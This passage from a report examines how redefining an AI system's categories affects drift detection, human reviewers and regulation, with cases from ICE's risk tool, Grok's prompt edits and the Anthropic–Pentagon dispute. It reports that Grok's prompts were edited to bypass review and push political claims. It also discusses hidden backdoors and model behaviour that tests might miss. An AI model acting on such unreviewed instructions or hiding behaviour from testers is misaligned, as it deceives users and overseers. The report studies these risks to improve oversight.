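| Seven methods without labels | 0.998–0.999 | 0.500 |
| Measuring the actual errors | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect scores on corrupted images are good evidence that these methods work for input shift, at least with batches this large. But the scores measure how well a method ranks batches, not how close its estimates are. Average thresholded confidence was off by an average of about 6 percentage points, while averaging the model's confidence was off by about 23.

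With shuffled labels, all the methods fell to exactly 0.500. Sanderink points out that the design guarantees this, and also proves more generally that if a change leaves all the inputs as they were, no statistic computed from them can do better than guessing.

One of the seven methods measured disagreement between two models, which Solozobov calls the most promising sign of an attack that leaves the inputs looking normal. This method will miss a redefinition if both models still use the old definition, because they will keep agreeing with each other. It could help if one model read the edited policy and the other had learned the old categories from examples. Disagreement would then show that the first model had responded to the edit, though not that it had done so correctly.

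Newer methods mostly let operators handle more kinds of input change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a radar detector's error rate using the mix of labels in its training data as a reference, and most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true rate. After a redefinition, that reference would describe the old category. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with population changes and data faults that occur together. It also notes that methods in this field commonly assume a fixed p(y given x), which a redefinition changes.

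### When old labels outweigh new ones

Labels collected before an edit can hide the edit's effects, even in a system that can request new ones. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that chooses among several prediction rules, occasionally buying a label to help it decide. To save money, it stops buying labels once the ones it can still afford couldn't change its choice.

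In one simulation, inputs from two groups arrived in batches. In each group, the most common correct label applied to 72.5% of inputs and the second most common to 22.5%. Halfway through, the researchers swapped these percentages between the two labels. The inputs, the predictions and the size of each group stayed the same, so the swap resembles a redefinition. The table gives accuracy over the last 50 batches and the number of labels acquired during them.

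| What the controller does with old labels | Accuracy without the swap | Labels bought | Accuracy after the swap | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all at full weight | 72.2% | 0 | 22.5% | 0 |
| Discards them after every batch | 62.6% | 150 | 64.1% | 150 |
| Cuts their weight by a tenth per batch | 72.2% | 150 | 67.7% | 150 |
| Keeps them all, but buys one check label per batch | 72.2% | 50 | 27.2% | 73 |
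| Also discards a group's labels when a check is surprising | 71.8% | 132 | 55.4% | 125 |

When old labels kept their full weight, the controller had so much evidence for its original choice that it requested no more labels and never detected the swap. Reducing the weight of old labels recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the controller typically settled on the best rule after about seven batches.

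Requesting one check label per batch hardly helped. The controller received labels that contradicted its choice, but older labels outnumbered them. Discarding old labels after an unexpected result worked better, but caused about 19 resets when the definition had not changed.

This small simulation had only five runs. Protecting against a reversal also costs money even when none occurs. On real pictures, a version with a change detector bought 263 labels, compared with 144 without one, and was slightly less accurate. Zhang and colleagues got better results with more complex controllers, but repeated changes were still difficult to handle.

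A company can miss a changed definition if it measures recall on old and new labels together. Suppose the resale website tests its model on 10,000 scams from its archive and 200 that it labelled after editing the definition. The model catches 90% of the old ones and 63% of the new ones, but the combined figure is 89.5%. To see the drop, the site has to calculate recall separately for the new labels.

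### The cost of fresh labels

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if any kind of shift is possible, old labels and unlabelled new inputs can't determine how a model treats each category, but a labelled audit can. For K categories and a margin of error ε, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to:

K log K / ε²

Halving the margin of error therefore takes four times as many labels. Rare categories need more labelling, because someone has to label many other cases to find examples. On the resale website, 200 scams would be enough to estimate recall to within about 7 percentage points. Finding 200 in a random sample would mean labelling more than 1,300 posts, or 20,000 if scams were 1% of posts.

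*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reduces the labelling needed to estimate true and false positive rates by combining a small labelled sample with many unlabelled cases. The labels in that sample would still have to follow the new definition.

Another option is to use early signs of the outcome. Sanderink mainly studies a model that ranks shares by their expected return over 20 trading days. One monitor checks the returns after five days instead of waiting for the full result. In a simulation on historical data, it detected 10 of 21 breakdowns in the model's rankings, while a monitor that waited for the full results detected 5 at the same rate of false alarms. When both detected a breakdown, the early monitor was typically 25 trading days faster.

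This works because the right answer eventually becomes clear from the stock market. After a redefinition, somebody has to read a product description and apply the new rule to determine whether it is "misleading". User reports may not help much, since users may not know the rule. But a person with the new policy can label a post the same day, whereas Solozobov notes that a lender may need one to three years to learn whether a loan was good.

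### Using a record of the edit

Drift is hard to detect partly because nobody knows when it began. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that real data usually lacks this information, so it tests detectors by adding artificial drift, including swapped labels. But an edit to a definition happens at an exact time, which the operator can record along with the old and new wording.

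Lamaakal's tests suggest how much a record of the edit helps, at least when the rules are precise enough for software to compare. One method ignored the record and retrained the model when ADWIN, a standard detector that monitors a stream of results for a change in the average, raised an alarm. Its accuracy under the new rules was 87.6%, compared with 92.3% for Lamaakal's own method, which starts from the recorded edit. The ADWIN method also took more than twice as long. It reprocessed almost twice as many old records but found only 66% of those whose labels had changed, while Lamaakal's method found about 95%.

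A record also makes the ordinary charts more useful. If the resale website's operators know that the definition widened on Monday, they can label a small sample and estimate that an extra 5% of posts now count as scams. If the model recognised these as well as it did the old ones, the share of posts flagged would rise from 13.5% to 17.5%. If the share is still 13.5% on Friday, the edit has probably had no effect on the model. Without the record, the same flat line would suggest that nothing was wrong.

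## How do changed categories affect the people who supervise the system?

Editing a category also affects the people who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Categories determine which cases reach a human reviewer, and managers judge the system by statistics broken down by category. Reviewers' own sense of what belongs in a category can also change, even when no one has edited it.

### Which cases reach a person

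Suppose a website sends every post labelled "threat" to three moderators, who have 18 hours a day between them.

| Definition of "threat" | Posts sent for review each day | Time per post |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that name a person and a place | 30 | 36 minutes |
| Any threat of violence | 180 | 6 minutes |
| Any threat, or any wish that someone comes to harm | 1,080 | 1 minute |

The site starts with the middle definition, and the moderators agree with 140 of the 180 labels, or 78%. When the operator switches to the narrow definition, only clear cases are left, and the moderators agree with 29 of the 30 labels, or 97%. The moderators no longer see 111 posts a day that they used to confirm as threats, but their manager might conclude from the higher agreement rate that the classifier has improved.

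Under the widest definition, moderators receive every post but have a minute for each. Moderators in a hurry will probably accept more of the model's labels, because disagreeing usually takes more thought than agreeing. A rule that requires human review wouldn't prevent this, because a human would still review every case.

Yuval Abraham's article *"Lavender"* (April 2024), in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, describes a much more serious case. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine they had used AI to help choose people to bomb in Gaza. They said a system called Lavender rated residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants.

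According to these sources, the army had reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even if civilians were nearby. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. Officers could investigate a few dozen commanders by hand but not tens of thousands of ordinary members, so the army turned to automation.

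One source said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system started to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry, whom this source did not consider militants. One officer described using a lower threshold on days with too few targets.

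One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the article says the main check was whether the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each name would take more than 18 years of full-time work. The sources said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. That figure also depends on the definition, because checkers using the broad one would count a civil defence worker as a correct answer.

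The Israeli military denied the central claims, telling the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and military orders. The changing definitions and 20-second reviews remain allegations by anonymous officers.

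### How an edit changes the statistics

A narrower definition of "incident" lowers the incident rate even if nothing else changes. Suppose a company runs delivery robots that make 10,000 trips a month, and it counts any contact with a person or object as an incident. From April, it counts only contacts that cause injury or damage.

| Month | Harmless contacts | Contacts causing harm | Incidents per 1,000 trips, old definition | Incidents per 1,000 trips, new definition |
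|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 28 | 12 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| April | 28 | 12 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| May | 42 | 18 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

The company reported a rate of 4.0 for March and 1.2 for April, a fall of 70%, although the robots hit the same number of things in both months. In May there were 50% more contacts of both kinds than in March, but the reported rate of 1.8 was still less than half of March's.

If only a share s of the old incidents still counts after the edit, the reported rate is multiplied by s. Events can then become 1/s times as common before the reported rate returns to its old level. Here s is 0.3, so contacts could more than triple before anyone comparing the two figures saw an increase.

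The drop in the incident rate doesn't necessarily mean anyone was dishonest. Someone may have changed the definition to spare staff from filling in forms about harmless bumps, and a different team may have drawn the chart. But if the company gives its robots more freedom when the incident rate is low, the new definition will also have loosened supervision.

### The Risk Classification Assessment

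One well-documented example of an edit to software that advises human decision-makers comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). When ICE arrests someone for an immigration offence, its officers generally have 48 hours to decide whether to hold the person until a hearing. Officers can release many of these people, with or without bond (money a person forfeits by failing to appear), if the person poses little danger and is likely to attend the hearing.

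Since about 2013, immigration officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help them decide whether to detain someone. An officer answers dozens of questions about things like family ties and criminal history. The program, which isn't a machine-learning model, adds up points, rates the person's danger and flight risk as low, medium or high, and makes a recommendation. Koulish and Evans (2022) note in *Risk Classification Assessment in Immigration Detention* that the tool was meant to curb detention by limiting it to people who posed a risk.

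The program originally had four possible recommendations: release, release on bond, detain without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. According to the complaint in a New York lawsuit, ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017, which left detention as the only substantive recommendation.

ICE did not dispute that it had removed the release option. *Petitioners’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 6 June 2017 email to field offices about the change. According to the email, all the program's recommendations would now comply with that year's executive orders on immigration. Lawyers for the detained people wrote the brief, so it gives one side's account, but it draws on ICE's own documents and an ICE official's sworn testimony.

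They also describe a second edit, which changed who counted as high risk. A total of 10 points was enough for that category. Their expert compared the scoring rules and concluded that ICE appeared to have changed the points for how a person had entered the country:

| Entry | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful, after 2014 | 14 | 14 |
| Unlawful, before 2014 | 0 | 14 |
| Date unknown | 1 | 14 |

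If this is right, someone who crossed the border unlawfully in 1995 and has lived quietly ever since could go from low risk to high risk overnight. An officer who looked only at the rating could not tell that the person's circumstances had not changed.

#### The release figures

The figures come from ICE's own records for its New York office. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed them for the plaintiffs, and Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, sets out the results:

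| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: given bond | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low-risk cases: released | 40% (348 of 874) | 3% (9 of 322) |
| Low-risk cases: given bond | 7% (61 of 874) | 1% (3 of 322) |

Even these figures depend on definitions. According to the complaint, as summarised in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, the share of low-risk people released fell from 47% to 3%. But only the 47% includes people given bond. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) includes them in both periods and gives a fall from 47% to 4%.

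"Low risk" may not mean the same thing in the two periods either, if ICE changed the scoring. Low-risk people made up about 6.5% of cases before the edit and 4.7% after it. A stricter definition would produce that drop, but so could a change in whom ICE arrested. A stricter definition should leave a group that is easier to release, so it can't explain why releases fell. The release figures for all cases, which don't depend on the risk ratings, also fell sharply.

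The edit probably didn't cause the whole fall. Another study, *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, found that officers began departing from the program's recommendations in February 2017, about four months before ICE removed the release option. An officer who detained a low-risk person in March 2017 might have been overriding a recommendation to release. By July, the same decision could not have been an override. A supervisor who watched the override rate could have noticed the change in officers' behaviour in the spring, but after the June edit the rate would no longer have included this kind of disagreement.

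It also made releases exceptions. An officer who wanted to release someone now had to go against a recommendation to detain, or wait for a case that the program left to a supervisor. Auditors can later adopt the same view of what is normal. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that inspectors examined 266 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which ICE had released someone whom the program recommended detaining. In 71% of them, officers hadn't given enough justification. Checking these releases is reasonable, but an audit limited to them can't find people whom ICE detained unnecessarily on the program's advice.

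The same inspectors found that the ICE office that oversaw the program had disbanded in January 2017, and that nobody had reassigned its duties. When ICE removed the release option five months later, no office was responsible for assessing what the change would do.

#### How the change came to light

ICE told its field offices about the edit but not the public. Reuters reported it on 20 June 2018, just over a year later. *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (Austin, 2018), a records request from the next month, quotes the Reuters article, in which an ICE spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed the "release" recommendation and noted that staff could override the program. Austin asked for the program's questions, weights and possible outcomes, and a record of each decision. The New York Civil Liberties Union had to sue to get the data.

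According to Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*, the government described the edit as aligning ICE's processes with an executive order. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* quotes a government statement that the program could still make recommendations about bond. This conflicts with the plaintiffs' evidence that the program had lost this ability around 2015.

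In court, ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. It said that officers considered each person individually, that most people it arrested in New York had criminal convictions or pending charges, and that more released people nationwide were missing their hearings. Judge Hellerstein replied that ICE had not shown that any of this changed markedly around 2017, and that ICE's own data strongly indicated a no-release policy. He made only a preliminary finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win. In March 2020 he ordered the New York office to stop using any practice stricter than those in place before 6 June 2017.

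The order didn't restore the old program. Eight months later, an ICE official testified that the office was still using the edited version and taking its recommendations into account. The office had added a worksheet for officers to record their reasons, but according to Belsher and colleagues, nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets.

Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that the two sides settled in 2022, with ICE still disputing the allegations. ICE agreed to consider release in every case. But from March 2022 to February 2025, the New York office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, according to Newsday, and Hellerstein ruled that it was breaching the settlement. By then, restoring the release option alone would probably not have been enough, because officers had spent years detaining almost everyone.

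### When reviewers' own categories move

Reviewers can also change a category without meaning to. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. This share stayed the same for one group and gradually fell to 6% for the other.

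As blue dots became rarer, people in the second group, unlike those in the first, started to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened mostly with ambiguous shades, since hardly anyone mistakes a very purple dot for a blue one. It persisted when the researchers warned participants about it, and even when they instructed and paid them to resist it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer shades blue.

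The same thing happened with less trivial categories. Participants began to judge neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject harmless research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

Widening a category can hide an improvement. Suppose moderators rate posts for severity and call anything at level 6 or above harmful, which at first covers 300 of every 1,000 posts. The site then reduces that number to 100. If the moderators have also started to count the 150 posts at level 5, they will report 250 harmful posts. Harm by the original standard has fallen by two-thirds, but the reported figure has fallen by only a sixth. If the site trains a classifier on these labels, the classifier will learn the wider category too.

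Whether reviewers widen or narrow a category as its members become rarer can depend on feedback. *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that people widened the category when nobody told them whether their answers were right. With feedback after each answer, they tended to narrow it and miss more of the rare cases. Most moderators get little reliable feedback, so they may be more likely to widen their categories, but security screeners who regularly get test items could narrow theirs.

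People who evaluate language models also change their criteria as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners used a tool that suggests criteria, collects the user's grades for some of a model's outputs, and picks automatic checks that agree with those grades. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of error. Others reinterpreted a criterion to fit what the model usually did.

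The researchers called this criteria drift. They argued that it is partly unavoidable, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. The study had only nine participants and used models that are now old, but the difficulty comes from the graders and would exist with a better model. As a result, grades from a single afternoon can follow two different definitions, and an automatic check that matches the early grades may contradict the later ones.

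A supervisor can measure this kind of drift by mixing some old cases into the queue without marking them as old. If moderators called 20 of 50 posts harmful in January and call 29 of the same 50 harmful in June, their standard has probably changed. The check takes little time, though moderators may remember the more striking posts.

### Corrections and convenient edits

Some redefinitions correct earlier errors that a rule against changing categories would preserve. If most of the delivery robots' harmless contacts were with leaves and plastic bags, the old incident rate was misleading and the new one is better. The reviewers in Shankar and colleagues' study may have understood the task better by the end than at the start.

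The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) found ICE's program time-consuming and "not effective in determining which aliens to release". Boing Boing (2018) reports that the program made no recommendation in nearly 20% of cases in its first year, and officers overrode nearly 22% of its decisions. ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, and the override rate fell to 7.6%. The rate may have fallen because the program had become better at assessing risk, or because ICE had adjusted it to recommend what officers were already doing.

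To tell a correction from a convenient edit, a supervisor can count the same events under both definitions, for the months before and after the change. For the robots, this would show that the drop from 4.0 to 1.2 came entirely from the wording. It wouldn't show which definition was better, so the supervisor could then read some of the cases that changed category. The records of the 28 harmless contacts in March, for example, could be checked to see whether the robots had brushed against leaves or bumped into children who happened not to get hurt.

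Evidence that doesn't depend on either definition also helps. The robot company could check insurance claims, and supervisors of ICE's program could check how many released people missed their hearings or committed crimes. If people who had entered unlawfully before 2014 missed hearings as often as later arrivals, there would be a case for giving them the same 14 points. But the reason given in the June 2017 email was compliance with executive orders, not an error in the scores. A government may change its detention policy, subject to the law, but that is different from correcting a risk assessment, and officers who still see "high risk" can easily mistake one for the other.

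The direction of the changes is weaker evidence. A correction often moves some cases up and others down, whereas the reported change to the entry points only moved people up. But an honest correction can also move every case in the same direction, as with the leaves. Still, if every reclassified case improves the figures of the team that made the edit, somebody outside that team should read the cases.

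## Who may change a category, and who must approve it today?

In most organisations, anyone with access to the settings can change a category, and no law requires a second person to approve it. A gaming forum, for example, can change its definition of cheating at any time. The main exceptions are products that can injure people or help make important decisions about them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, the EU's AI Act covers a list of high-risk uses, and the US military has a directive on autonomous weapons. These rules are mostly written for manufacturers changing a product, so they are hard to apply when a user edits the sentence that defines a category.

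### Medical devices in the United States

Once the FDA has cleared a medical device, the company normally has to apply again before making a major change to the device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that the company wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and can later make the changes in the plan without a new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

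As FDA (2024) explained when it announced the earlier version, a plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for someone to test each one.
2. A protocol for developing, validating and introducing them. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results that a new version has to achieve.
3. An assessment of their impact, meaning the benefits and risks of each change and how the company will limit the risks.

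Suppose a company sells software that sorts chest X-rays into "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung". The guidance expects changes under a plan to keep the device within its intended use, which suggests these answers:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more X-rays to reduce false alarms | Yes, this is the typical case |
| Accept images from another make of X-ray machine | Yes, with suitable tests |
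| Move the alarm threshold | Probably, if the plan gives a range and a minimum sensitivity |
| Add "pneumonia" as a third category | Probably not, because the device would diagnose a second disease |
| Use the labels to decide which patients can go home | No, this is a different use |

A new output category isn't automatically forbidden, but it will often change what the device is for. In one FDA example, the maker of an intensive-care monitor planned to retrain its model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model could also predict that a patient was about to become unstable. The maker's plan covered reducing false alarms, but selling the monitor as a predictor would require a new application.

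A plan covers what the manufacturer does. If the X-ray software had a text box where a hospital could type its own findings, the manufacturer could hardly list every finding in advance, let alone test them all. The public may also learn little about what a plan allows. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits which found that FDA submissions persistently left out technical details needed to judge a model's reliability and changes to it.

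### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the clearest rule about operators who change what a system is for. The Act calls the company that develops a system, or sells it under its own name, the provider. It calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer, which this report calls the operator. Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and migration. Before selling such a system, the provider must have it assessed against requirements for accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight and similar matters. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does this assessment itself, so even a full assessment may involve no outside approval.

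A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change counts as one if it is made after the system is on the market, the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count. This resembles the FDA's plans, except that a regulator often doesn't have to approve those changes.

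An operator takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company might buy a general text classifier to sort customer emails into "complaint" and "question". Then someone in the personnel department changes the categories to "strong candidate" and "weak candidate" and gives it job applications. The weights haven't changed, but the company is now using the system for hiring. It would have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and carry out the assessment as if it had built the system. The original provider would have to help by supplying information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

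The answer is less clear when an edit leaves the system's purpose unchanged. Suppose an employer already uses a high-risk system to rank applicants and rewrites "relevant experience" to exclude anything before a career break. This could easily disadvantage women, but the system is still for hiring. Whether the edit counts as a substantial modification depends on whether it affects compliance and whether the provider planned for it. A provider that advertises editable criteria can argue that it foresaw edits of this kind. If it describes them broadly in its first assessment, fewer later edits will need to be assessed, although a vague description should make the first assessment harder to pass.

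None of these duties apply yet. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and the law firm Cooley gives the new dates:

| Systems | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The last date applies to older systems that public authorities already use. Other systems lawfully on the market before their date can stay there without meeting the new rules, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The Act doesn't specify whether rewriting a category definition changes the design, so a company with an old system has a reason to describe any edit as a settings change. It might also leave a bad definition alone, because correcting it could bring the whole system under the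 rules.

The EU AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military purposes, and content moderation isn't on its high-risk list. A social media site that rewrites its definition of harassment may have duties under other EU laws, but the Act wouldn't require an assessment of the new wording.

### Weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets the US rules on autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

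The directive requires further testing of changes made to a weapon system after it passes its first operational tests. This includes rerunning software tests to check that safety features still work. Senior officials also have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, intended targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

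Suppose a flying munition accepts typed descriptions of targets, and a soldier changes "truck carrying a rocket launcher" to "truck". The directive doesn't directly address whether this counts as a change to the system. The army could argue that typing a target is ordinary use of a feature it has already tested, like entering coordinates. But testing the feature isn't enough. As Draper's runway results suggest, a new description can perform far worse than the tested ones, and a soldier would have no way to know.

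"Truck" may also count as a new set of intended targets, since it covers a great many civilian vehicles. That would suggest a new senior review is needed, but only if the weapon counts as autonomous. If the soldier picks out a particular truck on a screen, a human has clearly selected the target. If the soldier types "truck" and the munition determines which objects qualify, it is debatable whether the soldier has selected a specific group of targets. Under a lenient reading, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review, even though the model chooses which objects to attack.

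Unarmed drones are outside Directive 3000.09, so a drone that only reports rocket launchers can have its categories rewritten without any review under the directive, even though people may fire at what it reports. The law of war still applies to those people, and to the soldier with the munition, whatever the software's categories are.

### Edits to prompts and other run-time text

Afdideh and colleagues' August 2026 paper examines how rules treat changes that don't alter a model's weights. It lists 48 ways of adapting a trained model, from retraining to rewriting a prompt. The researchers found that existing change-control frameworks don't always make clear how to treat updates to prompts, reference documents and other material that a model reads at run time.

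They distinguish text that lasts for one request from text that an organisation maintains. A doctor's question affects one answer, but a hospital's standing instructions affect every patient until somebody edits them. Their example is a hospital that adapts a model in three layers to write radiology reports:

| Layer | What the hospital can change | How the rules might treat a change |
|---|---|---|
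| A small add-on trained on 5,000 of the hospital's reports | Weights | A strong candidate for review as a substantial modification in the EU, and possibly suitable for an FDA plan |
| A library of clinical guidelines that the model consults | Reference text | Separate from a change to the weights, though transparency duties may apply |
| Standing instructions on how to lay out a report | Prompt | Also separate, and needs its own documentation |

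Suppose the model follows a library rule to recommend a follow-up scan for any lung nodule of at least 6 mm, and an administrator raises the threshold to 8 mm. Patients with 7 mm nodules would stop getting the recommendation. This change could matter more to those patients than retraining the add-on, but it is much less clear how it would come up for review.

Some rules measure a change by how much compute it uses. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. Afdideh and colleagues report Hacker and Holweg's objection that this threshold may miss changes that need little compute but substantially alter a model's behaviour. The threshold is a sensible way to decide who must document a large model's training, but it can't catch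 a category redefined by editing a prompt, because that uses no training compute.

The catalogue leaves out moderation filters and rules that software applies to a model's output. The researchers explain that this only limits the scope of their paper and that regulators may well care about such controls. As a result, the 48 techniques don't include confidence thresholds or the keyword table in the drone-payload system, although these are some of the easiest things for an operator to change.

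There is a good case for not requiring approval of every text edit. If a website had to wait three months for permission to add a new kind of scam to its policy, many people would be defrauded in the meantime. Afdideh and colleagues argue that the legal consequences of a change should depend on intended use and risk as well as technique, so the same edit might need review in a hospital and none in a customer-support chatbot. They still advise organisations to document recurring updates to this kind of text, whether or not a regulator counts them as changes to the model. That seems right, since keeping a record takes little work and doesn't delay the update.

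### The Grok prompt changes

Three incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show what can happen when people edit such text without proper review. xAI develops the chatbot Grok and runs it on the social network X, so no outside customer or supplier had to agree to the changes.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because Grok would reveal its prompt. The instruction in effect created a category of sources for Grok to disregard. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

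The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

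Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI traced this to an update on the night of 7 July to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. This led Grok to match the tone of extremist posts. The instructions were active for about 16 hours. xAI apologised, removed the old code and said it would publish the new prompt.

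xAI didn't report that anyone had bypassed review in July. This makes the third incident more worrying in one way, because a rule that every prompt edit needs a reviewer may not help if the reviewer checks one file and other software adds text to it later. Claude Code has a similar trap, where leaving out a marker can remove built-in rules that a reviewer never sees. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders notice a bad edit, but only if the published text matches what the model receives.

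Grok's failures were also unusually easy to notice because its strange political replies were public, and thousands of people complained within hours. If somebody had slightly changed which posts Grok treated as trustworthy, or edited a bank's definition of a suspicious payment, there might have been no complaints.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The developer may also want to set some limits that the operator cannot change. It can do this by contract, much as a company can use Claude Code's rule tiers to restrict its own programmers. In 2026 such contractual limits led to a legal fight between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War.

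According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their terms allowed more than the commercial ones, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

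On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed in early March.

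#### Supplier influence as a risk

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", that new data from Anthropic could degrade the model, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. On this view, a supplier that can influence a deployed model is a security risk, particularly if the supplier disagrees with how the customer wants to use it.

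The evidence in the California case didn't support the claim about deployed models. Once Anthropic hands over a model, it can't access, alter or shut it down, or read the department's prompts. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each version before they use it. The government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still argued that it couldn't trust the company.

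The government's argument is stronger when it concerns the next model instead of the current one. The developer controls how it trains each replacement, and nobody can yet inspect a large model's weights and rule out hidden behaviour. Tests might miss a model that behaves differently only in rare circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify the decision. But every AI supplier has this kind of influence, so the argument depends on Anthropic being less trustworthy than the others. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Michael was still negotiating with the company the day after the formal determination, and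 wrote that they were "very close".

#### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains, the designations relied on different statutes.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 supply-chain law |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims, including those against a designation under a separate defence procurement law |
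| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Appeals court in Washington | Received Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

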